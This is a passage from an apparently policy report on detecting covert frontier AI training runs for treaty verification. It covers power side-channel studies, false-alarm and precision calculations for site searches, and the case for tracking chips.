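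Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip ten million times a second. They recorded 930 five-second traces while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen. Its F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, averaged 0.955 across the three categories. They also recorded 680 traces in which the operator tried to make training look like inference. An improved detector caught at least 99% of the training when the operator used any of three of the four strategies they tested.

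An inspector is more likely to be able to measure the power of a whole facility than of each chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on a facility's power supply. The rhythm of a real training run drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so a test that looks for a single fixed frequency can lose track of it. Their detector follows the drift:

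1. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. Within each frame, it measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency compared with the typical level. This is the contrast.
3. It searches for the path from frame to frame with the highest score.
4. It reports training if that score exceeds a threshold.

The score is:

score = (total contrast along the path − total frequency change) / number of frames

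The score subtracts one unit of contrast for each 0.0625 cycles per second that a path changes in frequency. Training scores highly because a path can follow its drifting rhythm with few large jumps in frequency. Inference produces fluctuations at many frequencies, so no slowly changing path stays well above the rest.

Kimpson and colleagues chose a 1% false alarm rate, setting the threshold so that 1% of simulated innocent traces would exceed it. At that rate, the detector caught between 96% and 100% of 200 simulated training traces, depending on how much the rhythm drifted. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98% without drift but only 23% with moderate drift.

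The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Electricity billing records, usually taken every 15 minutes or every hour, would be useless for this, as would occasional thermal satellite images.

Even a 1% false alarm rate is too high if an inspector acts on every five-minute reading. A day has 288 such readings, so each innocent site would produce about three false alarms daily. Kimpson and colleagues instead combined the evidence from successive readings and raised an alarm only when enough had accumulated. In 2,000 simulated days without a dominant training run, this method produced three false alarms, or 0.15%.

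They also tested operators who knew how the detector worked and tried to evade it. The most effective strategy hid training in 73% of the five-minute periods, but the combined test still caught 87% of runs within a day. In an experiment with a small model, the strategy required about 93% more computation to reach the same result. If the increase were the same at frontier scale, the operator would need about 360,000 H100e instead of 186,000 to finish in 90 days, which would rule out many of today's candidates.

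The main weakness of this study is that all of the power traces were simulated. The study based its training traces on published measurements, but it had to use its own model of inference, which has not been checked against a real facility. Some innocent work also draws power in a regular rhythm, including large batches of inference and programs unrelated to AI, and chips' own power controls can produce a similar signal. A 1% false alarm rate in the simulation could be much higher at a site with many such loads.

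The detector would also flag a site that was legally training smaller models. A hidden run might also be only a small part of a site's work. In simulations, the detector worked when the main training run used as little as 20% of the power for AI work, but a 90-day frontier run would need only one-eighth (12.5%) of the chips at Colossus 2.

Temporary access could reduce some of these errors. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an inspector could review a site's code and record its power use while it is doing permitted work. Inspectors could then compare later readings with that baseline. Kimpson and colleagues point out that a real detector needs examples from the site that are known to be free of training, and the baseline would also provide these.

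### What the error rates leave open

The studies that come closest to identifying training rely on access that an outside searcher does not have:

| Evidence | Task | Result | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer's classifier, in *How to Catch a GPU* | Recognize data centers | Found all above 10 MW and none of the four below | None |
| *GATR* | Find fracking wells | Found 94%; 90% of detections were correct | None |
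| Gargiulo and Kulp | Separate training, inference and other computing | 97% accuracy on one chip | Probe on the chip's power cables |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Separate training from inference | Found 96–100% in simulations at a 1% false alarm rate | Meter on the facility's power supply |

The power studies would therefore be most useful to inspectors looking for a hidden run at a declared site. They offer little help to a state searching from outside, and analysts should not apply their error rates to satellite images or utility records.

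Measuring a low false alarm rate would also require a large sample. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a tester would need about 300 innocent sites and no false alarms at any of them. Only about 50 sites in the world could host a frontier run on their own. If a method raised no false alarms at 50 innocent sites, that would show only that its rate at similar new sites was probably below 6%. Testers could include smaller data centers, but a method might perform differently on those.

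The 10% false alarm rate used in earlier examples is therefore only an illustration. The available research does not show whether the real rate for an outside search would be closer to 1% or 30%.

### Tracking chips or searching for sites

These difficulties strengthen Scher and Thiergart's case for tracking chips. They think site searches might work if only data centers with more than 50,000 AI chips matter, but they expect chip tracking to be more reliable. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could record new chips there and follow them to the data centers where they are installed.

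Other parts of the supply chain are even more concentrated. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Tracking chips also remains useful as the number needed for a dangerous model falls, while the data centers involved become smaller and harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings. If inspectors tracked every new chip, they would need to search sites only for chips sold before tracking began.

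Chips could eventually help verify their own locations. A chip would reply to signals from servers in known places, and because no signal can travel faster than light, its reply time would put an upper limit on its distance from each server. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that this method would take two to four years to develop. The method would also require chips that are secure against tampering.

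The reason to keep searching for sites is that millions of chips have already been sold, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of where they are. *How to Catch a GPU* cites Epoch AI's estimates for a stock of 20.2 million chips, which match Epoch AI's end-of-2025 total in H100e. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. After allowing for chips that investigators could probably trace, *How to Catch a GPU* suggests that on the order of a million might remain unaccounted for. That would be enough for five frontier sites, and the world's stock has roughly doubled since then.

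Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, and Epoch AI has located less than half of the world's AI computing capacity. Chip tracking also requires manufacturers and governments to cooperate, so site searches are especially important before an agreement takes effect and for monitoring countries that do not join.

Baker and colleagues propose a verification system with six main layers: security features in chips, devices that monitor network traffic, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They consider satellite images less robust than these layers but still a useful supplement.

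Chip records and site searches would work better together. If the records showed that 200,000 H100e were missing, and the chips were as efficient as those at Colossus 2, they would need about 170 MW of IT power to run. Searchers could then look for unexplained sites that together had roughly that much power and had opened since the chips were sold.

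## Probability calculations: what the count does to precision

The precision formula, sK / (sK + fN), needs the number of covert sites K, the number of innocent sites N, the detection rate s and the false alarm rate f. The earlier sections supply four useful values of N:

- 50, the central estimate of sites that could host a run of 10²⁷ operations alone
- 200, roughly the number of working AI data centers if those Epoch AI has not located are as large as those it has
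- 450, the number of AI data centers if the unlocated ones average a third of that size
- 1,300, close to the number of hyperscale data centers, with or without AI chips

The highest of these is also near the top of an older range. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Pilz and Heim's 2023 estimate of data centers above 10 MW had a 70% confidence interval of 335 to 1,325. They thought it was probably an undercount, because they lacked data on Chinese sites and on many sites that businesses run for their own use.

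The table assumes a detection rate of 90%, about the target in nuclear safeguards modeling. The false alarm rates of 5% and 1% are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real rate for an outside search.

| Innocent sites | False alarm rate | Expected false flags | Precision, no covert sites | Precision, one covert site | Precision, five covert sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 2.5 | 0% | 26% | 64% |
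| 50 | 1% | 0.5 | 0% | 64% | 90% |
| 200 | 5% | 10 | 0% | 8% | 31% |
| 200 | 1% | 2 | 0% | 31% | 69% |
| 450 | 5% | 22.5 | 0% | 4% | 17% |
| 450 | 1% | 4.5 | 0% | 17% | 50% |
| 1,300 | 5% | 65 | 0% | 1.4% | 6.5% |
| 1,300 | 1% | 13 | 0% | 6.5% | 26% |

Several figures appear twice because cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% has the same effect on precision as having five covert sites instead of one. Both make the odds that a flag is right five times higher.

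A flag with 4% precision still justifies a closer look at the site. Before the search, each of the 451 sites had about a 0.2% chance of being the covert one, and the flag makes that site about 17 times more likely to be it. But the flag would be a very weak basis for accusing a government of breaking a treaty.

### The precedent in computer security

People often judge an alarm by the accuracy of its test and forget how rare the thing it tests for is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this idea to software that watches computers for break-ins. A longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), considers a small office network that each day produces a million log records and suffers two break-ins. Each break-in leaves traces in ten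 records, so only one record in 50,000 is related to a break-in.

Software that caught every break-in would still need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of break-ins at that false alarm rate, the share of real alarms would fall to 58%. If it caught every break-in but had a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the share would be about 2%. Axelsson concluded that the main limit on these systems was their ability to suppress false alarms, not to recognize break-ins. Several of the detectors tested at the time had false alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high.

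Axelsson also considered studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most would stop trusting a system if half its alarms were false. An intelligence agency may be more patient than a plant operator. But if one site is covert, only one row of the table gives an alarm at least even odds of being correct, the one with 50 innocent sites and a 1% false alarm rate.

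Axelsson expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more records while break-ins were unlikely to increase as quickly. Similarly, the number of data centers will probably grow faster than the number of covert sites.

A site search can tolerate a much higher false alarm rate than the comparison suggests, because one covert site among 450 is more than a hundred times as common as one suspicious record among 50,000. However, each false alarm is more serious. A security officer can dismiss one by reading a log, while a treaty inspector may have to use up one of a few visits and start a diplomatic dispute.

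### How low the false alarm rate must be

A searcher who wants precision of at least p can rearrange the formula to find the highest acceptable false alarm rate:

sK / (sK + fN) ≥ p

sK(1 − p) ≥ pfN

f ≤ sK(1 − p) / (pN)

For even odds (p = 50%) with one covert site among 450 innocent ones, f can be at most 0.9 / 450, or 0.2%. The table gives the limits for other targets, again with one covert site and a 90% detection rate.

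| Innocent sites | For 20% precision | For 50% precision | For 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.2% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 200 | 1.8% | 0.45% | 0.05% |
| 450 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 1,300 | 0.28% | 0.07% | 0.008% |

For a flag to have at least even odds of being correct, all the innocent sites in the world can together produce no more than 0.9 false flags on average. To show with 95% confidence that a test's false-flag rate is that low, evaluators would have to try it on more than three times as many innocent sites as there are to search, however many there are. For a search of 450 sites, they would need about 1,500 innocent sites.

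Inspectors may not need even odds that a flag is right. With seven visits a year, they could check every flag from a single search of 450 sites if the false alarm rate were about 1.4%, although only about one flag in eight would be right. A government that planned to impose sanctions without a visit would want precision closer to 90%, which requires a false alarm rate of 0.02%.

Lower treaty limits make these targets much harder to meet. *How to Catch a GPU* compares treaty proposals, four of which would prohibit training above a fixed number of operations, with limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. A run of 10²⁴ operations needs only about 186 H100e for 90 days, or about 0.16 MW on hardware like that at Colossus 2. Pilz and Heim estimated that the world had 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW. Even odds that a flagged data center is a real case would therefore require a false alarm rate between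 0.003% and 0.009%.

The detection rate would also fall. A facility with 100 H100e fits in a 12-meter container, and its cooling units look like those on many commercial buildings. An outside search is not a realistic way to find violations of limits this low.

### Growth in the number of candidates

To keep precision the same, the false alarm rate must halve each time the number of innocent sites, N, doubles. The table shows the required rate for the projected numbers of sites with at least 160 MW, still with one covert site and 90% detection.

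| Date and scenario | Candidate sites | Highest false alarm rate for even odds | Precision at 5% false alarms | Precision at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | 50 | 1.8% | 26% | 64% |
| End of 2027, low | 70 | 1.3% | 20% | 56% |
| End of 2027, middle | 95 | 0.95% | 16% | 49% |
| End of 2027, high | 120 | 0.75% | 13% | 43% |
| End of 2028, low | 90 | 1.0% | 17% | 50% |
| End of 2028, middle | 130 | 0.7% | 12% | 41% |
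| End of 2028, high | 240 | 0.38% | 7% | 27% |

To keep its current precision, a detection method would have to halve its false alarm rate about every 18 months in the middle scenario and every year in the high scenario. Satellite images will probably improve, but sharper images don't help much when an innocent data center really does look like a covert one.

An agreement that covers only sites at least half as large as the biggest avoids most of this problem. The number of such sites will probably stay below ten, and with ten innocent sites, a false alarm rate of 9% is low enough to give even odds that a flagged site is a real violator.

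### Checking every month

A search that happens once is unlikely to coincide with a training run that lasts 90 days, so a searcher would want to check repeatedly. Each check is another chance for a false alarm. If the checks are independent, the probability that an innocent site triggers at least one false flag in m checks is:

1 − (1 − f)^m

At a 1% false alarm rate, twelve monthly checks give each innocent site an 11% chance of at least one false flag during the year. At a 5% rate, the chance is 46%. Among 450 innocent sites, the 1% rate would lead to false flags at about 51 sites over the year, compared with four or five in a single check.

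The chance of catching the covert site rises much less, from 90% to 99.9% over the roughly three checks that a 90-day run would face. By the end of the year, the precision of the list of flagged sites would have fallen from 17% to about 2%, or from 64% to 15% with 50 innocent sites.

These results are too pessimistic if the same innocent sites cause the false alarms each time. In the extreme case, the same four or five innocent sites are flagged all year, and inspectors need to visit them only once. If half of the false alarm rate comes from permanent features, such as unusual cooling equipment, and half from chance, about 28 innocent sites would be flagged during the year.

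Inspectors can record the harmless cause of a persistent false alarm and ignore similar alarms later, but a violator could exploit that. Kimpson and colleagues describe this risk for power meters. Astronomers who search for gravitational waves keep a catalogue of signals from their own instruments and discard anything that matches. An inspector could keep a similar list for each data center, but an operator who knew what was on it could adjust a training run to match a listed signal. A data center that inspectors had already visited and cleared would also be attractive to a violator.

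Another way to limit false alarms is to wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) starts from the dilemma Axelsson described, that responding to every signal is costly when most are false, but ignoring the signals makes the system useless. The paper proposes waiting-time policies as a middle course.

For a site search, the simplest such policy is to act only after flags in two consecutive months. If chance causes all the false alarms, an innocent site has a 1% × 1%, or 0.01%, chance of being flagged in both months of any consecutive pair. The 450 innocent sites would then produce about one false alarm every two years. A covert run that lasted for three checks would have an 89% chance of being flagged twice in a row. Precision over the year would be about 64%, compared with 2% from acting on every flag.

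The policy does nothing about persistent false alarms, and it uses up at least a month of a run that may last only three.

Kimpson and colleagues refine this idea. They compare each five-minute power reading with 5,000 readings from simulated innocent activity and calculate p, roughly the share of simulated readings that look at least as much like training. They convert p into a factor, 1 / (2√p), and multiply the factors together as readings arrive. A reading with p = 0.01 gives a factor of 5, while a typical innocent reading gives about 0.7. The alarm sounds when the running product exceeds 1,000, which takes five consecutive readings with p = 0.01, or 25 minutes.

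At an innocent site, the factors average 1, so the product has no tendency to grow. The probability that it ever reaches 1,000 is less than 0.1%, no matter how long the monitoring lasts. At that rate, 450 innocent sites with meters would produce fewer than one false alarm in total, on average. But the guarantee assumes that one innocent reading doesn't influence the next. Kimpson and colleagues warn that a background load lasting for weeks could violate that assumption at a real facility.

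### When some sites are more suspect than others

All of these calculations treat every candidate as equally likely to be covert, which a competent analyst would not do. A data center that a listed company has described to its investors is less suspicious than an unmarked complex beside a military base. The odds form of the formula also works for individual sites, with each site's own starting odds in place of K / N. With 90% detection and 5% false alarms, a flag multiplies those odds by 18. If analysts already gave a site a 10% chance of being covert, the flag raises it to 67%, which can justify an inspection. If they gave it 0.1%, the flag raises it to only 1.8%, which can justify almost no action.

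Nationality is one reason to treat sites differently. The United States does not need to search its own territory for Chinese violations, and China plausibly has between 3 and 20 sites with at least 160 MW for AI. With 20 innocent sites and a 5% false alarm rate, precision would be 47%, compared with 26% for a worldwide search with 50 innocent sites. China would find it harder to check the United States, which has most of the candidate sites. The American advantage shrinks if Chinese developers can train in rented data centers abroad.

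Declarations can narrow the search further. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, investigators have traced 78% of the world's AI chips to their owners and might eventually account for about 95%. Suppose analysts could match the same shares of the 450 AI data centers to an owner and a declared purpose, and that the one covert facility is among the remaining sites.

| Sites removed from the search | Innocent sites left | Precision at 5% false alarms | Precision at 1% false alarms |
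|---|---|---|---|
| None | 450 | 4% | 17% |
| 78% | 100 | 15% | 47% |
| 95% | 22 | 45% | 80% |

Removing 95% of the sites improves precision at least as much as cutting the false alarm rate by a factor of 20, without a better sensor. This is the best response to the pessimistic figures for large counts. Real searches would probably gain less, because tracing a chip's owner does not locate the chip. The sites left unexplained may also be unusual, which would make them more likely to cause false alarms. If the false alarm rate among the remaining 22 sites were 20% instead of 5%, precision would be 17%.

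The larger danger is removing the covert facility by mistake, perhaps because it has a plausible owner and false paperwork. If there were a 20% chance of that, the search would find the facility 72% of the time instead of 90%. To make declarations harder to fake, Baker and colleagues suggest that suppliers of specialized data center equipment could disclose what they have sold and to whom, and that inspectors could check a building's design for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear sites.

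None of this helps against a hidden run, which by definition takes place at a known data center. Suppose the run is equally likely to be at any of the 450 sites. If analysts remove 95% of the sites because their owners are known, about 22 remain, with a 5% chance that one of them hosts the run. At a 5% false alarm rate, precision is still about 4%, but the chance of catching the run falls from 90% to about 4%.

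Ruling out a hidden training run at a known data center requires the operator's cooperation, so a state searching from outside must still treat nearly all the counted sites as candidates.

### Adding a second signal

Axelsson observed that security measures often work best together, but asked how anyone could be sure that a combination was at least as good as its parts. For flags, that depends on whether their errors are independent.

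Suppose a searcher has two signals, each with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate, and acts only when both flag the same site. If the errors are independent, the combined false alarm rate is 5% × 5%, or 0.25%, and the combined detection rate is 90% × 90%, or 81%. With one covert site among 450 innocent ones, requiring both signals raises precision from 4% to 42%. With 50 innocent sites, it raises precision from 26% to 87%. However, the search also misses 19% of covert sites instead of 10%.

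The gain disappears quickly if both signals tend to flag the same innocent sites. The table varies the chance that an innocent site flagged by one signal is also flagged by the other, with the number of innocent sites fixed at 450 and the combined detection rate at 81%.

| Chance that the second signal repeats the first one's false alarm | Combined false alarm rate | Expected false flags | Precision |
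|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 0.25% | 1.1 | 42% |
| 25% | 1.25% | 5.6 | 13% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 11.3 | 7% |
| 100% | 5% | 22.5 | 3% |

Precision is slightly lower in the last row than with one signal, because the second signal misses some covert sites and removes no false alarms.

Heat and power draw are likely to have correlated errors, since almost all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat. A bitcoin mine or a data center full of ordinary servers will produce both signals. Among the methods Wasil and colleagues discuss, customs data complement infrared images better than power data do, because a large heat source does not cause a shipment of AI chips to appear in trade records. Informants are useful for the same reason, and Scher and Thiergart include spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews among the sources that could add confidence that no secret project exists.

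Two reports can share an error even when different organizations publish them. Satellite images are independent of what a company announces, and the Federation of American Scientists presents them as a layer of independent verification. But its study draws on Epoch AI's project, to which the study's author contributed, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks. Estimates within one database can share errors too. When Epoch AI mistook the condensers at Microsoft's Wisconsin site for cooling towers, any estimate of chips or cost based on the resulting power figure would also have been wrong.

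Requiring two signals also lets a violator avoid detection by defeating just one. Scher and Thiergart point out that military reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to a few hundred megawatts, while 100,000 H100 chips need about 130 MW, so a state might be able to power a covert facility without using the grid. If that cut the detection rate of a grid-based signal to 20%, requiring both signals would catch only 18% of covert sites.

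A better approach is to weigh the two signals instead of requiring both to flag a site. In the example, each flag multiplies the odds by 18, and each clear result divides them by about 9.5. One flag and one clear result would therefore nearly double a site's odds, so analysts could keep it on the list while they looked for other evidence. They could also use cheap satellite images to narrow 450 sites to about 23, then focus scarce intelligence resources on those. Both methods still assume that the two signals' errors are independent.

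### Which unknown matters most

The odds that a flag is right are sK / (fN), where s is the detection rate, K the number of covert sites, f the false alarm rate and N the number of innocent sites. Doubling f, doubling N or halving K would each halve these odds, so how much each unknown matters depends on how uncertain it is.

The table starts from 50 innocent sites, one covert site, a 5% false alarm rate and a 90% detection rate, which give a precision of 26%. It then changes one value at a time. The ranges for the count and the size threshold come from the earlier estimates, while the other ranges are rough judgments. A searcher who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a single covert site exists would use 0.1 as the expected number of covert sites.

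| Unknown | Worst to best value for the searcher | Precision | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 50% to 100% | 17% to 29% | 2 times |
| Number of sites that could host the run alone | 95 to 30 | 16% to 38% | 3 times |
| Kinds of sites included in the search | 1,300 to 50 | 1.4% to 26% | 26 times |
| False alarm rate | 30% to 1% | 6% to 64% | 30 times |
| Expected number of covert sites | 0.1 to 5 | 3% to 64% | 50 times |

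Once a searcher has chosen a size threshold, uncertainty in the count affects precision less than uncertainty in the false alarm rate does. Better counts of frontier sites would improve precision estimates by a factor of three at most, while a test that narrowed down the false alarm rate could improve them by much more. The choice of threshold and the ability to exclude data centers without AI chips matter almost as much as the false alarm rate.

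The number of covert sites has the widest range and is the hardest to narrow, because a searcher can learn little about it from the number of flags. With 450 innocent sites and a 5% false alarm rate, a search would produce an average of 22.5 false flags, but the total could easily be four or five higher or lower by chance. Each covert site adds only 0.9 flags on average, so a searcher who received 24 flags could not tell whether there were no covert sites or several.

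Two governments may therefore disagree about how likely the same flag is to indicate covert training, because they began with different suspicions. They might still agree on how much the flag should change the odds, since it multiplies them by s / f, which does not depend on the number of covert sites. That ratio is currently uncertain. With 90% detection, a flag would multiply the odds by 90 if the false alarm rate were 1%, but by only 3 if it were 30%.
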